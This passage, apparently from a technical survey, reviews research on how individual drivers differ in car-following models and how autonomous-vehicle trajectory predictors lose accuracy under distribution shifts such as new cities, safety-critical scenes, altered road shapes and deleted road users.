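Engineers cannot estimate $\lambda$, the term that captures differences in how people act, without recordings of drivers in the new city. With enough of these, they can measure the predictor's error there directly.

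## Measurements of how drivers differ and change

Recordings of real driving are needed to find out how much of the variance a model leaves unexplained lies between drivers and how much within them. Ideally, many people would drive through the same situation many times, but in road recordings each driver meets different traffic in a different car, often for less than a minute. When the fitted parameters of two drivers differ, the cause may therefore be the drivers themselves, the traffic, the cars, or a formula that describes neither driver well.

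### Three drivers in Stuttgart

After fitting the IDM to their three city recordings, Kesting and Treiber ran each driver's parameters on the other two recordings and measured the error in the simulated gap:

| Recording | Driver 1's parameters | Driver 2's parameters | Driver 3's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 20.7% | 28.8% | 28.7% |
| Driver 2 | 35.2% | 26.2% | 40.1% |
| Driver 3 | 41.1% | 27.0% | 13.0% |

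Using driver 1's parameters instead of driver 3's own to predict driver 3 raises the error from 13.0% to 41.1%. Driver 2's parameters, however, do almost as well on the other recordings as on driver 2's own. Using them for every driver gives an average error of 27.3%, compared with 20.0% when each driver has a separate set. Individual fitting therefore removes about a quarter of the error here, but this overstates the benefit because the 20.0% comes from scoring each fit on the recording used to produce it.

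The drivers also faced different situations, since only driver 3 had any open road. With one recording per driver, nobody can tell how much of the 41.1% comes from the driver rather than the situation. Telling them apart would require a second recording of the same driver.

Kesting and Treiber concluded that variation within each driver accounts for a large part of the fitting errors, but their direct evidence, which comes from driver 3, leaves most of that driver's error unexplained. Driver 3 stopped at three red lights and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 metres, a spread of 25 centimetres in the same simple action. The IDM has only one number for this gap, and the best compromise, 1.458 metres, leaves an error of 7.9%. That must be the error during the stops alone, because none of the gaps differs from the compromise by more than about 11% and the stops fill only about 15% of the recording.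 Averaged over the whole recording, the error from the stops is about 3%, while the best fit by the same measure had an error of 18.0%. If the driver was just as inconsistent while moving, the inconsistency would account for an error nearer 7.9%, which is still less than half of the total.

### What the three fits predict in one situation

The practical effect of different parameters is easier to see in a single forecast. Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 m/s and closing at 5 m/s on a car 25 metres ahead. These are the parameters that Kesting and Treiber found with their mixed error measure, a compromise between measures that emphasise small and large gaps:

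| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed $v_0$ | 69.9 m/s | 69.9 m/s | 16.1 m/s |
| Time gap $T$ | 1.12 s | 1.43 s | 1.30 s |
| Standstill gap $s_0$ | 2.33 m | 2.82 m | 1.52 m |
| Maximum acceleration $a$ | 1.23 m/s² | 0.977 m/s² | 1.56 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking $b$ | 3.20 m/s² | 0.994 m/s² | 0.633 m/s² |
| Desired gap $s^*$ in this situation | 26.1 m | 42.5 m | 39.7 m |
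| Resulting acceleration | −0.1 m/s² | −1.8 m/s² | −2.6 m/s² |

For driver 1, the desired gap is $2.33 + 10 \times 1.12 + 50/(2\sqrt{1.23 \times 3.20}) = 26.1$ metres, only slightly more than the actual gap, so the formula predicts very little braking. It predicts firm braking for driver 3.

The IDM recomputes acceleration throughout, so driver 1 brakes harder as the gap shrinks, and driver 3 brakes less as it slows down. With the car ahead at a steady 5 m/s, the three drivers cover about 19.1, 17.3 and 17.0 metres in two seconds. The largest difference is then about 2 metres, and it is still growing because driver 1 is travelling at 8.9 m/s and driver 3 at 7.6 m/s. If each driver held its initial acceleration for the two seconds, driver 1 would cover 19.8 metres and driver 3 would cover 14.8, a difference of 5 metres.

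Most of the difference between drivers 1 and 3 comes from the comfortable braking $b$. Replacing only driver 1's $b$ with driver 3's changes the acceleration from −0.1 to −2.2 m/s². However, Kesting and Treiber report that $b$ is one of the parameters their recordings determine poorly. The example therefore shows how far apart two fitted drivers can be, but is much weaker evidence that the two people would have braked so differently.

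### Hundreds of drivers in the same traffic

Aerial filming solves part of the problem because it records many drivers on the same road in the same traffic. In the 2000s, Saskia Ossen, Serge Hoogendoorn and colleagues in the Netherlands fitted car-following models to motorway traffic filmed from a helicopter. They found such large differences between drivers that different formulas might suit different drivers.

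The simplest formula that van Hinsbergen, van Lint and colleagues consider in *Bayesian Calibration of Car-Following Models*, presented in 2009, dates from 1958 and has a single parameter. The follower's acceleration, after a delay, is this parameter multiplied by the speed difference to the car ahead. They report that the parameter ranged from 0.17 to 0.74 per second across the drivers in the original study, with a mean of 0.37, and that fits by Ossen and colleagues roughly confirmed this range. A driver closing at 5 m/s would therefore slow at 0.85 m/s² at the low end, comparable to lifting off the accelerator, and at 3.7 m/s² at the high end, which is hard braking.

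Van Hinsbergen and colleagues tested which of two formulas better described each of 222 drivers on about 500 metres of congested motorway near Utrecht. A more flexible formula always fits at least as well, so they scored each formula by multiplying the quality of its fit by a penalty for flexibility. They again found differences between drivers.

The weakness of this design is that each driver was recorded for only 10 to 40 seconds, with 100 to 400 measurements taken a tenth of a second apart. Van Hinsbergen and colleagues deliberately set aside changes within a driver. But a 20-second clip is too short to distinguish a generally cautious driver from an ordinary one who is briefly being cautious, so some of the variation across the 222 drivers may be change over time rather than lasting difference.

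### One set of parameters, separate sets, or a compromise

Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, measured how much individual parameters improve a short forecast. They fitted the model in three ways to 20 pairs of vehicles from the highD motorway recordings, ten with a car following and ten with a truck following, using only pairs that stayed together for more than 50 seconds. A pooled fit gives all followers of one vehicle type the same five parameters. A per-driver fit gives each follower a separate set and risks overfitting a short recording. A hierarchical fit also gives each follower individual parameters but pulls them towards the group's average, most strongly when there is little data for that driver.

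Zhang and Sun also compared two assumptions about the part of the acceleration that the formula leaves unexplained. The usual assumption is that the error at each moment is independent of the error just before. The alternative is that errors persist, so that a driver who is braking harder than the formula predicts will probably still be doing so half a second later. In their model the correlation between errors a time $\tau$ apart is

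$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

and the fitted time scale $\ell$ was between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. At 1.5 seconds apart, errors have a correlation of about 0.6. At 3 seconds it is about 0.14, and by 5 seconds almost nothing is left. The last figure depends partly on the shape of curve they chose, since to save computation they cut the recordings into four-second pieces and treated the pieces as unrelated.

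The table gives the typical error in the gap, in metres, when Zhang and Sun simulated one of the car drivers and one of the truck drivers for three seconds at a time:

| Driver and assumption about errors | Pooled | Hierarchical | Per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driver, independent errors | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Car driver, persistent errors | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Truck driver, independent errors | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
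| Truck driver, persistent errors | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

With independent errors, using the car driver's own parameters cut the error in the forecast gap by a quarter, much as in Stuttgart. Letting errors persist over time cut it by about half without individual parameters, and adding the driver's own parameters then reduced it by only another two centimetres. Individual parameters still reduced the remaining error in forecast acceleration from 0.22 to 0.10 m/s², but this barely improved the gap forecast over three seconds. These results come from two drivers whose recordings were also in the fitting data, so the benefit for a new driver could well be smaller.

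Persistence in driving behavior falls between a lasting trait and pure chance, and a predictor can infer some of it from the recent track. Zhang and Sun also cite earlier work in which the most accurate deep-learning model of car-following used about ten seconds of history, ten times what the Waymo benchmark provides.

Their fits also show that an estimated IDM parameter can be an unreliable measure of a driver. The truck driver's estimated desired speed was 16.8 m/s in the per-driver fit and 30.2 m/s in the hierarchical one. As in two of the Stuttgart recordings, the data included no open-road driving to determine this speed, so the estimate depends on the assumptions in the fit.

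### One driver in several regimes

The regime-switching model of Zhang and colleagues, which gives the IDM several parameter sets and lets a driver move between them, offers the most detailed picture of change within one driver. They fitted it to 100 pairs from highD, mostly in slow traffic. With five regimes, the fit produced these values:

| Regime | Time gap | Standstill gap | Maximum acceleration | Desired gap at 5 m/s |
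|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive following | 0.44 s | 1.2 m | 0.90 m/s² | 3.4 m |
| High-speed seeking | 0.71 s | 1.2 m | 0.62 m/s² | 4.7 m |
| Steady following | 0.90 s | 2.2 m | 0.37 m/s² | 6.7 m |
| Cautious following | 1.60 s | 4.3 m | 0.13 m/s² | 12.3 m |
| Congested cruising | 3.09 s | 10.2 m | 0.07 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| One regime for everything | 0.86 s | 2.7 m | 0.14 m/s² | 7.0 m |

The last column is calculated from the formula for a driver moving at the same speed as the car ahead. The bottom row shows the averaging problem in real data. A driver whose maximum acceleration is 0.14 m/s² would need more than a minute and a half to reach 50 km/h, and no motorway driver accelerates that slowly.

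Zhang and colleagues track several drivers' regimes over time. One driver moves between cautious following, congested cruising and steady following within a minute, as fast traffic becomes a queue. This driver's fitted desired gap at 5 m/s ranges from 6.7 to 25.7 metres. The fitted time gap ranges from 0.90 to 3.09 seconds, far wider than the range of 1.12 to 1.43 seconds across the three Stuttgart drivers. Another driver stays in the two most aggressive regimes throughout, in both fast and dense traffic. The dataset therefore shows both change within a driver and lasting differences between drivers.

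Some of these regime changes may not be changes in the driver. Congested cruising, with its very long time gap, appears most often when a car is approaching slower traffic. A driver who can see a queue several cars ahead will slow down early, but the IDM uses only the nearest car, so the fit can reproduce early braking only by assigning the driver a very long desired gap. Kesting and Treiber found that adding an explicit reaction time did not improve their fits, and they inferred that drivers compensate for their reaction time by anticipating. A formula that included anticipation might explain some of the apparent regime switching with constant parameters.

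In *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a driver's current regime, such as accelerating behind a leader or standing still, improves a forecast. They used 15 minutes of rush-hour traffic on Interstate 80 in California, training on 856 pairs of vehicles in three lanes and testing on 185 pairs in another lane. One network uses the last second of driving to estimate which of six regimes the driver is in. A second network predicts the next acceleration from that estimate, the gap and the speeds.

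Adding the regime input to the same kind of network reduced the mean squared error in acceleration from 0.835 to 0.375 and in the gap from 26.05 to 19.25 m². The typical gap error fell from about 5.1 to 4.4 metres, compared with 6.6 metres for a fitted IDM. The median error fell by only 7%, so most of the gain came from a minority of difficult trajectories, and at low speed the network without the regime input forecast the gap slightly better. The regimes are defined by whether a car's speed is rising, falling or steady, so a correct regime estimate already partly predicts acceleration. This may be why the acceleration forecasts improved so much more than the gap forecasts.

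All the weights in this model stay fixed after training. The improvement comes from a better estimate of what the driver is doing now, and the model has no information about who the driver is. The test also involved little distribution shift, because the test lane is on the same road as the training data and covers the same 15 minutes.

### Separating the driver from the car and the road

*DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) has by far the largest dataset in this group. The data are driving logs from volunteers who mounted a windscreen device running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. After every stretch in which the system was driving was removed, 975 hours of human driving remained, 581 of them in motion, from 465 drivers and 115 vehicle models. Coverage is uneven. The median driver contributed about 20 minutes of movement, and the ten most recorded drivers account for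 39% of the total.

The central finding is that differences in driving situation and vehicle are easily mistaken for differences in driving style. Wang and colleagues built models that predict a driver's behaviour statistics from the type of situation, the speed range and the vehicle, with no information about the driver. These models explained 29 to 60% of the variance. Anyone comparing raw averages, such as one driver's usual following distance against another's, would wrongly attribute that share to the drivers themselves.

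A signal specific to the driver remains after the correction. To measure it, the researchers trained a network to recognise drivers from one-minute windows of speed, acceleration, path curvature and related signals, then tested it on drivers who were not in its training data. Its score is how often it rates two windows from the same driver as more alike than two from different drivers, so guessing scores 0.5. With five minutes of reference driving per person, the network scored 0.935.

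They then repeated the test on 14,868 pairs of windows matched for vehicle model, type of situation, speed range and, in car-following, time gap. The score fell to 0.811. The score for simple summary statistics of the driving fell from 0.707 to 0.550, close to guessing. A network given only the forward video scored 0.937 before matching, higher than the motion network, but 0.675 after, probably because it had mostly been recognising the places where each person drives.

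Matched pairs share a vehicle model but not the individual car, and most people in the dataset drive only one car, so the network could be using wear, calibration or the recording device as well as driving style to recognise drivers. Only seven drivers had enough data in two or more vehicle models for a controlled check. When the network was trained on a driver in one vehicle model and tested on the same person in another, it scored 0.750, compared with 0.816 within a single vehicle model. With only seven people, the uncertainty around the 0.750 is wide, from 0.64 to 0.86, but even the lower end is better than guessing.

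An autonomous vehicle would have less of this signal than the network did, because it cannot directly observe another car's pedal signals or steering inputs. Hiding the pedal signals lowered the network's score from 0.916 to 0.859, and hiding the steering inputs lowered it to 0.856.

### A few minutes of a driver's history

The recognition scores show that lasting differences between drivers exist. Wang and colleagues tested separately whether knowing about these differences improves predictions. Their model receives five seconds of a car's motion and predicts its acceleration and path curvature over the next one, three and five seconds. A personalised version has the same design but also receives a summary of a few minutes of that driver's earlier driving. Neither version was trained on data from the test drivers.

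The personalised version's error at five seconds was 0.8% lower, with a spread of 0.5 percentage points across three training runs. All three runs showed a gain, concentrated at short horizons. The average gain per driver was 0.18%, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, and predictions improved for only 51% of drivers.

The error here is a root-mean-square error, so a 0.8% reduction removes about 1.6% of the mean squared error. Measured from a few minutes of history, differences between drivers therefore accounted for about 1.6% of the variance that the generic model left unexplained. The true share could be larger, since a better method might extract more from the same history. The results depended heavily on the method. Feeding the same driver summary into the network by a different route turned the gain into a loss of 0.7%, and using the summary from the best driver-recognition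 network gave a loss of 0.2%. Evidently, the features that identify a driver differ from those that help predict the next five seconds.

Wang and colleagues also trained two models that output a distribution of possible futures, and adding driver information did improve the likelihoods from both in every run. One model gained 0.10 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of likelihood, which means that it gave about 10% more probability density to what the driver went on to do. The other gained 6.9 nats, with a spread of 4.3 between runs. Likelihoods in this dataset are heavy-tailed, so a few windows can dominate these averages. The researchers found this effect in their own work. In an early version of the test, the evaluated drives changed from run to run, and one model appeared to gain 1.16 nats. When the drives were held constant, the same model gained 0.07 nats.

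Personalisation improved the likelihood for 55% of 80 unseen drivers. The average gain was 2.4 nats, with an uncertainty range that just touches zero. Personalisation therefore helped the typical driver little but some drivers a good deal. This is more useful to a planner than one would expect from the 0.8% figure, because a driver who is unusually likely to go is dangerous even if the average forecast position barely changes.

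### Whether individuality is the main problem

Wang, Hu and Liu's argument for updating parameters depends on differences in behaviour that remain when the predictor's input is the same. In DriveDNA's results, these differences are small for ordinary motion over the next few seconds. Individual parameters helped more in Stuttgart, where they reduced error by a quarter, and for Zhang and Sun's car driver, where the reduction was about the same. Both results came from the IDM with independent errors, which has no memory of past motion. DriveDNA's generic network already sees the driver's last five seconds, so the personalised version can add only information that those seconds don't contain.

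Information about the situation also helped more than information about the person. In the DriveDNA experiments, adding features that capture movement in the forward video reduced the prediction error by about 1.5%, nearly twice the gain from adding the driver's history. In Zhou and colleagues' test, an estimate of the current regime cut the squared error in the gap by 26%. These figures come from different tasks, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of information for forecasting other cars. But both results suggest that knowing what a driver is doing and why would remove more error than knowing who the driver is.

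The case for individual differences is stronger for decisions that average prediction error barely reflects, such as whether a driver at a side road takes a gap or lets it pass. Two people who drive almost identically for an hour could still differ every time a five-second gap appears. Most five-second windows contain steady driving in which nearly everybody does the same thing, so these decisions have little effect on the average. Neither the car-following studies nor DriveDNA's prediction test scores such decisions.

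DriveDNA's models also predict the recorded car's own acceleration and curvature from its own sensors, whereas an autonomous vehicle must forecast the position of a stranger's car from outside, through noisy tracking, and will seldom have watched that driver for several minutes. Having less of the driver's history reduces the achievable gain from knowing the driver. But shorter and noisier input also makes the generic forecast worse, which leaves more error for that knowledge to correct.

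The sample is not typical either, because the volunteers skew towards one region and all chose to install an aftermarket assistance system. It may contain few of the drunk, reckless or very hesitant drivers who matter most to safety. If the rarest kinds of driver are missing, the 0.8% cannot include any gain a predictor would get from recognising them. All the car-following recordings also show people driving among other human drivers, and people may drive differently near an autonomous vehicle.

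## Open-loop tests on unfamiliar cities, roads and situations

The driver measurements above mostly compare people on the same roads. An autonomous vehicle deployed in a new city encounters unfamiliar drivers, junctions and weather all at once, with a predictor trained elsewhere. Researchers estimate the resulting loss of accuracy by training a predictor on one part of a dataset of recorded driving and testing it on a deliberately different part. These tests are open-loop, so they measure only prediction error.

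### Unfamiliar scenes and harder scenes

Benchmarks usually assign scenes to training and testing at random, so the test scenes share their cities, weather and often their streets with the training scenes. In a shifted split, researchers sort the scenes, for example by city or by how dangerous they look, and keep one group only for testing. If the error rises much more than under a random split, the predictor is less accurate outside its training conditions.

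The size of the rise in error is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a predictor misses by 2 metres in its training city and by 3 metres in a new one. The extra metre may come from unfamiliarity, or from faster traffic that is harder for any predictor to forecast. Testing a second predictor, trained in the new city on a similar amount of data, can separate the two explanations. If the second predictor misses by 2.8 metres there, unfamiliarity accounts for only 0.2 metres of the rise and harder traffic for the other 0.8. Many tests don't include this comparison.

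### From Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Yandex dataset, with 600,000 scenes from six places. Its standard split uses only Moscow for training and keeps Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor (Michigan), and scenes with rain or snow for the final test.

They tested two kinds of neural network, each predicting up to five paths. The first had a minFDE of 1.73 metres on new scenes from Moscow and 2.42 metres on the shifted scenes, a rise of 40%. The second went from 1.51 to 1.98 metres, a rise of 31%. Combining the predictions of five separately trained copies lowered most of the errors slightly, but they were still 39% and 34% higher on the shifted scenes. On a milder shifted set, from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, the single networks' errors were 23% and 15% higher than in Moscow.

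These figures combine the effects of a new city and new weather. Malinin and colleagues also trained no network on data from Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor, so some of the rise may reflect harder traffic. Their networks were little better than guessing at recognising shifted scenes. Guessing scores 50% on this task, and De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) have since raised the best score from 56.8% to 71.0% in *Forecasting the Past*.

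### Training on one dataset and testing on another

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) supplied the missing comparison by converting several public datasets to one format, training each model on one dataset and testing it on all of them. Every model used two seconds of history to forecast the next six seconds, for vehicles only. The table gives the results for MTR, a network with 60 million weights. The score is the minFDE plus a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to its closest path. The penalty never exceeds 1, so large differences in the table come from distance.

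| Training data | Trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Each column uses the same test scenes, so it shows the effect of the training data without differences in scene difficulty. On Waymo's scenes, the model trained on nuScenes has about three and a half times the error of the model trained on Waymo. On Argoverse 2, the model trained on Waymo has 75% more error than the model trained on Argoverse 2.

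On nuScenes, the Waymo model is 37% worse than the model trained on all three datasets. Its error is only 8% above the local model's, but the local model is a weak baseline because it was trained on just 32,000 trajectories.

Waymo is better training data partly because it is larger. To test for other causes, Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoBot, a network of 1.5 million weights, using 30,000 trajectories from each dataset. The model trained on Waymo still had the lowest average error across the three test sets, at 3.89, compared with 4.21 for Argoverse 2 and 4.91 for nuScenes. They attribute this to the variety of Waymo's data, which contain about twice the share of left and right turns and fewer trajectories that a simple extrapolation of past motion can predict. By their measure, 24% of Waymo's trajectories are in the easiest group, against 42% for nuScenes and 46%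 for Argoverse 2.

Training MTR on all three datasets reduced its error on nuScenes by 21%, mostly through better forecasts of manoeuvres that are rare there. The error fell from 8.13 to 2.98 on right-hand U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight driving. It hardly changed (4.25 to 4.20) in the hardest scenes, where simple extrapolation ends 50 to 100 metres from the true position. Because the combined training data include scenes from every dataset in the test, the bottom row shows the benefit of adding outside data to local data, not how the model would perform in a place where it has no local data.

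Datasets also differ in their sensors and labelling, so Feng and colleagues ran a further test inside one dataset, nuPlan. They trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one city at a time:

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

How much a model's performance drops between two cities depends on which one it was trained in. A model trained in Pittsburgh is 23% worse in Boston than the local model, but one trained in Boston is 71% worse in Pittsburgh. A symmetric measure of the distance between two cities, like the divergence terms in Ben-David and colleagues' bounds, can't describe this difference. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, which may explain why the Singapore model does worst elsewhere. Researchers have used the move from Boston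 to Singapore to test online adaptation.

### Holding out the dangerous scenes

Near misses are another source of unfamiliar scenes because they are rare everywhere. A random split scatters the few examples between training and testing. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro et al., 2023) scored each scene in Waymo's data for safety relevance and kept the highest-scoring ones for testing.

Stoler and colleagues score each road user on features of its own motion, such as speed and sudden braking, and on features of pairs, such as the time until two vehicles would collide on their present courses. A score based only on what happened would miss a driver who saw trouble early and braked gently. They therefore also compute a score for what would have happened if that road user had continued along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while everyone else moved as recorded, and they use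 the higher of the two. Their remedy for the shift reduced the collision rate of predicted paths by 10% on average.

Other researchers have held out scenes by lane shape or by unfamiliar combinations of traffic and road. Each group used its own split and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Navarro and colleagues designed ControlledShifts, published in August 2026, to compare several distribution shifts on the same basis. They divided about 45,000 Waymo scenes four times, each time with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

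One split of the data is random. Another is based on the number of road users in each scene that have no influence on the recording vehicle, such as cars in a distant car park. It holds out the scenes with the most of these road users and deletes them from the test scenes, which should barely change a good predictor's forecasts. The safety split adapts Stoler and colleagues' score to the recording vehicle's point of view and holds out the highest-scoring 15% of scenes. For the road-layout split, Navarro and colleagues turned each map into a network of connected points, grouped similar networks, and held out the most distinct groups, which were mainly long, straight corridors with few crossings.

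They trained four established networks on each division, along with a simple baseline, a small network that receives only the vehicle's own past motion and no map or other traffic. The table shows how the test error differs from the error on validation scenes, which resemble the training data:

| Held-out scenes | minFDE, mean of all five | minFDE, range of the four networks | minFDE, simple baseline | Collision rate, mean of all five |
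|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.7% to +1.3% | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users, deleted | +21% | +21% to +27% | +12% | −22% |
| Safety-relevant | +11% | +8% to +21% | +3% | +26% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | +13% | +8% to +37% | −5% | −5% |

The baseline helps to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. It never receives information about other road users, so deleting them cannot affect it, yet its error rises by 12% in the second row. The busiest scenes must therefore be harder to forecast for other reasons, which perhaps account for half of the 21%. The road-layout row is stronger evidence of unfamiliarity, because all four networks that use the map do worse on the straight corridors, while the baseline does slightly better on them. Wayformer and MTR do about 8% worse, and AutoBot, the smallest of the four, does 37% worse.

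Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division, so some of the differences are noise. The random split gives an idea of how much, as individual models' minFDE changed by at most 1.3% there but their collision rates changed by up to 7%. The 5% fall in collisions on unfamiliar layouts is therefore too small to mean much. The 22% fall in the second row is larger, but it is partly due to deleting road users, which leaves fewer to collide with.

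### Why the most accurate model collided more often

The safety-relevant split also shows how little displacement error can reveal about safety. These are the models' results on familiar validation scenes and on the held-out ones:

| Model | minFDE, familiar | minFDE, held out | Collision rate, familiar | Collision rate, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.11 m | 2.36 m | 5.2% | 6.6% |
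| AutoBot | 2.76 m | 3.35 m | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| MTR | 3.19 m | 3.52 m | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.83 m | 4.14 m | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Simple baseline | 10.96 m | 11.29 m | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Wayformer's predicted final positions are nearly five times closer to the true ones than the baseline's, but its predicted paths collide with other road users in a larger share of scenes. A collision here means that a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path. Navarro and colleagues conclude that the larger models' accuracy is mostly in the shape of the path and does not carry over to safety.

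There are probably two reasons. First, displacement scores count only the closest of the six paths, so a model's score doesn't get worse if one of the others goes through a neighbouring car. Second, the baseline's errors are large, but a path that ends 11 metres too far along an empty lane hits nothing, while a model that uses the map can offer a wider range of manoeuvres, including turns across other traffic, so its paths have more chances to hit another car.

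The test may also inflate the collision rate because it replays other cars as recorded. Suppose a driver waits at a side road, so a car on the main road passes at full speed. A predictor could reasonably include pulling out among its six paths, but the test would count that path as a collision, even though the main-road driver might have braked to avoid it. The collision rate is therefore a rough warning sign, but a poor estimate of how often crashes would happen.

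Relative changes can also mislead. AutoBot's collision rate rises by 45% on the safety-relevant scenes, the largest increase of any model, but it is still lower than any other model's rate on familiar scenes. The baseline's minFDE rises by only 3%, but it was already 11 metres on familiar scenes.

Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores, one for quality, measured against the baseline, and one for stability, measured against the same model's results under the random split. The two rankings are nearly opposite, with Wayformer first for quality and the baseline first for stability. The quality score can also hide weaknesses, because it averages all the measures. On the safety-relevant split, Wayformer scores 3.26 against the baseline's 1, with a roughly fivefold advantage in minFDE but a worse collision rate.

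### Bending the road

Instead of looking for unfamiliar scenes, researchers can make them by altering one feature of a recorded scene. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, changed the shape of the road ahead. If a point on the map lies $s_x$ metres ahead of the car and $s_y$ metres to the side, they move it sideways to

$$\tilde s_y = s_y + f(s_x - b)$$

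with $b$ set to 5 metres, so that the road behind the car and just in front of it stays the same. The function $f$ produces a single bend, a double bend or a rippling road. For the ripple it is $\gamma_1(1-\cos 2\pi\gamma_2 x)$. With the values in one of their examples, $\gamma_1 = 6$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.017$, the road swings 12 metres to the side and back every 59 metres.

Bahari and colleagues tried up to 60 alterations of each scene and kept the one that sent the largest part of the predicted path off the road. Paths predicted by LaneGCN, among the best predictors in a 2020 contest on Argoverse data, left the road in 1% of the original scenes and 66% of the altered ones. For two other networks, the rate rose from 1% to 63% and from 2% to 82%. Paths from a rule-based predictor that follows the centre of the lane never left the road.

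The 66% is the share of scenes where at least one alteration could make LaneGCN fail, so it is a worst case and not an estimate of how often LaneGCN would fail on a typical unfamiliar road. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places resembling their altered scenes, and found real roads where the predictor fails. These examples show that such failures can happen outside the experiment, but not how often.

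The altered scenes are also less natural than they look. Bahari and colleagues slowed the car's recorded approach whenever it exceeded the speed at which tyres would lose grip, $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient (0.7), $g$ is gravity and $R$ is the radius of the tightest bend. In the rippling example, that radius is about 15 metres, so the limit is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. A car can take the bend at that speed, but few people corner so hard. Real drivers also slow down as they approach a bend, and the predictor can use this recent motion to anticipate the turn. In the altered scene, the recorded motion comes from a driver who was responding to the original road.

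Bahari and colleagues suspect that the lack of this clue is one cause of the failures. In most of the training data, past motion indicates future motion, so a network can score well while making little use of the map. Retraining LaneGCN with altered scenes reduced its failure rate from 66% to 46% without changing its accuracy on the original scenes.

Later work found the same weakness in newer models. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports that bending the road raised Wayformer's off-road score on Argoverse 2 sixfold, from 0.68 to 4.16. Adding a training penalty for leaving the road cut the score on the altered scenes by more than half, to 1.69. The score on the original scenes also fell, to 0.28, so the relative degradation was still sixfold and does not reflect the improvement.

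Building the road into the predictor works better. *Stay on Track* (2023) presents a wrapper that describes positions by distance along the lane and offset from its centre, which reduced off-road predictions by over 90%. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025), 66% of a recent network's predictions on bent roads left the road, compared with 1% for a network guided by the road's edges. Neither method needs parameters that change during driving. But even when the predicted path stays on the road, the predictor may be wrong about whether the driver will stop.

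### Deleting cars that do not matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, produced the labels that Navarro and colleagues later used to identify irrelevant road users. Five people watched each scene in Waymo's validation data and marked every road user that could influence a human driving the recording vehicle. On average, only 13% of road users were marked by at least one person and so counted as relevant. Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the others and had several predictors forecast the recording vehicle's path again.

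On average, a scene's minADE rose or fell by 25% to 38% of its usual value, depending on the model. One model, MultiPath++, made better forecasts in 43% of scenes, and its average error rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. The error barely changed in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 metres.

In one of the worst cases Roelofs and colleagues examined, the model predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the surrounding cars were removed. They suspect that the networks use parked cars to work out where the road is, even though they are also given a map. A predictor that does this could fail on an empty street.

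Part of the effect may come from the test, because removing about 87% of the road users produces scenes unlike any in the training data. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the change shrank to between 8% and 16%. The labels also miss some relevant road users, because the instructions did not ask labelers to trace chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, labelers would mark only the nearest. Deleting the rest removes brake lights that a careful driver would watch, so a predictor may be right to change its forecast.

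### Whether more data closes the gap

More training data made the predictors in this test less sensitive to deletion. When Roelofs and colleagues increased the data for one model from 10% to 100% of the training set, the average change after deletion fell from 37% to 25% of the normal error. Most of that drop came early, and adding the last fifth of the data reduced the change by only about one percentage point.

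Feng and colleagues' results with AutoBot give a rough estimate of how much extra training data helps in new places. Increasing the training set from 30,000 Waymo trajectories to the full 1.8 million reduced the model's error by 23% on Waymo's own scenes, 20% on Argoverse 2 and 16% on nuScenes. These reductions were similar, so the gap between Waymo and the other datasets remained. On Argoverse 2, the model trained on 1.8 million Waymo trajectories still had 29% more error than one trained on 180,000 Argoverse 2 trajectories. AutoBot is small, and a larger network might gain more from the same data.

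The largest study of scale comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million weights on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They measured how the training loss, which is based on the likelihood of what road users did next, depends on the computation $C$ spent on training. To use a budget best, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 4.3 times larger and give it about 2.8 times as many examples. The best achievable loss followed

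$$L(C) = aC^{\,b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative. The first term keeps shrinking as computation grows. The constant $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computation does not lower, and the fit with a floor was significantly better than the fit without one. Displacement errors fell with scale in a similar way, as did failures in simulation.

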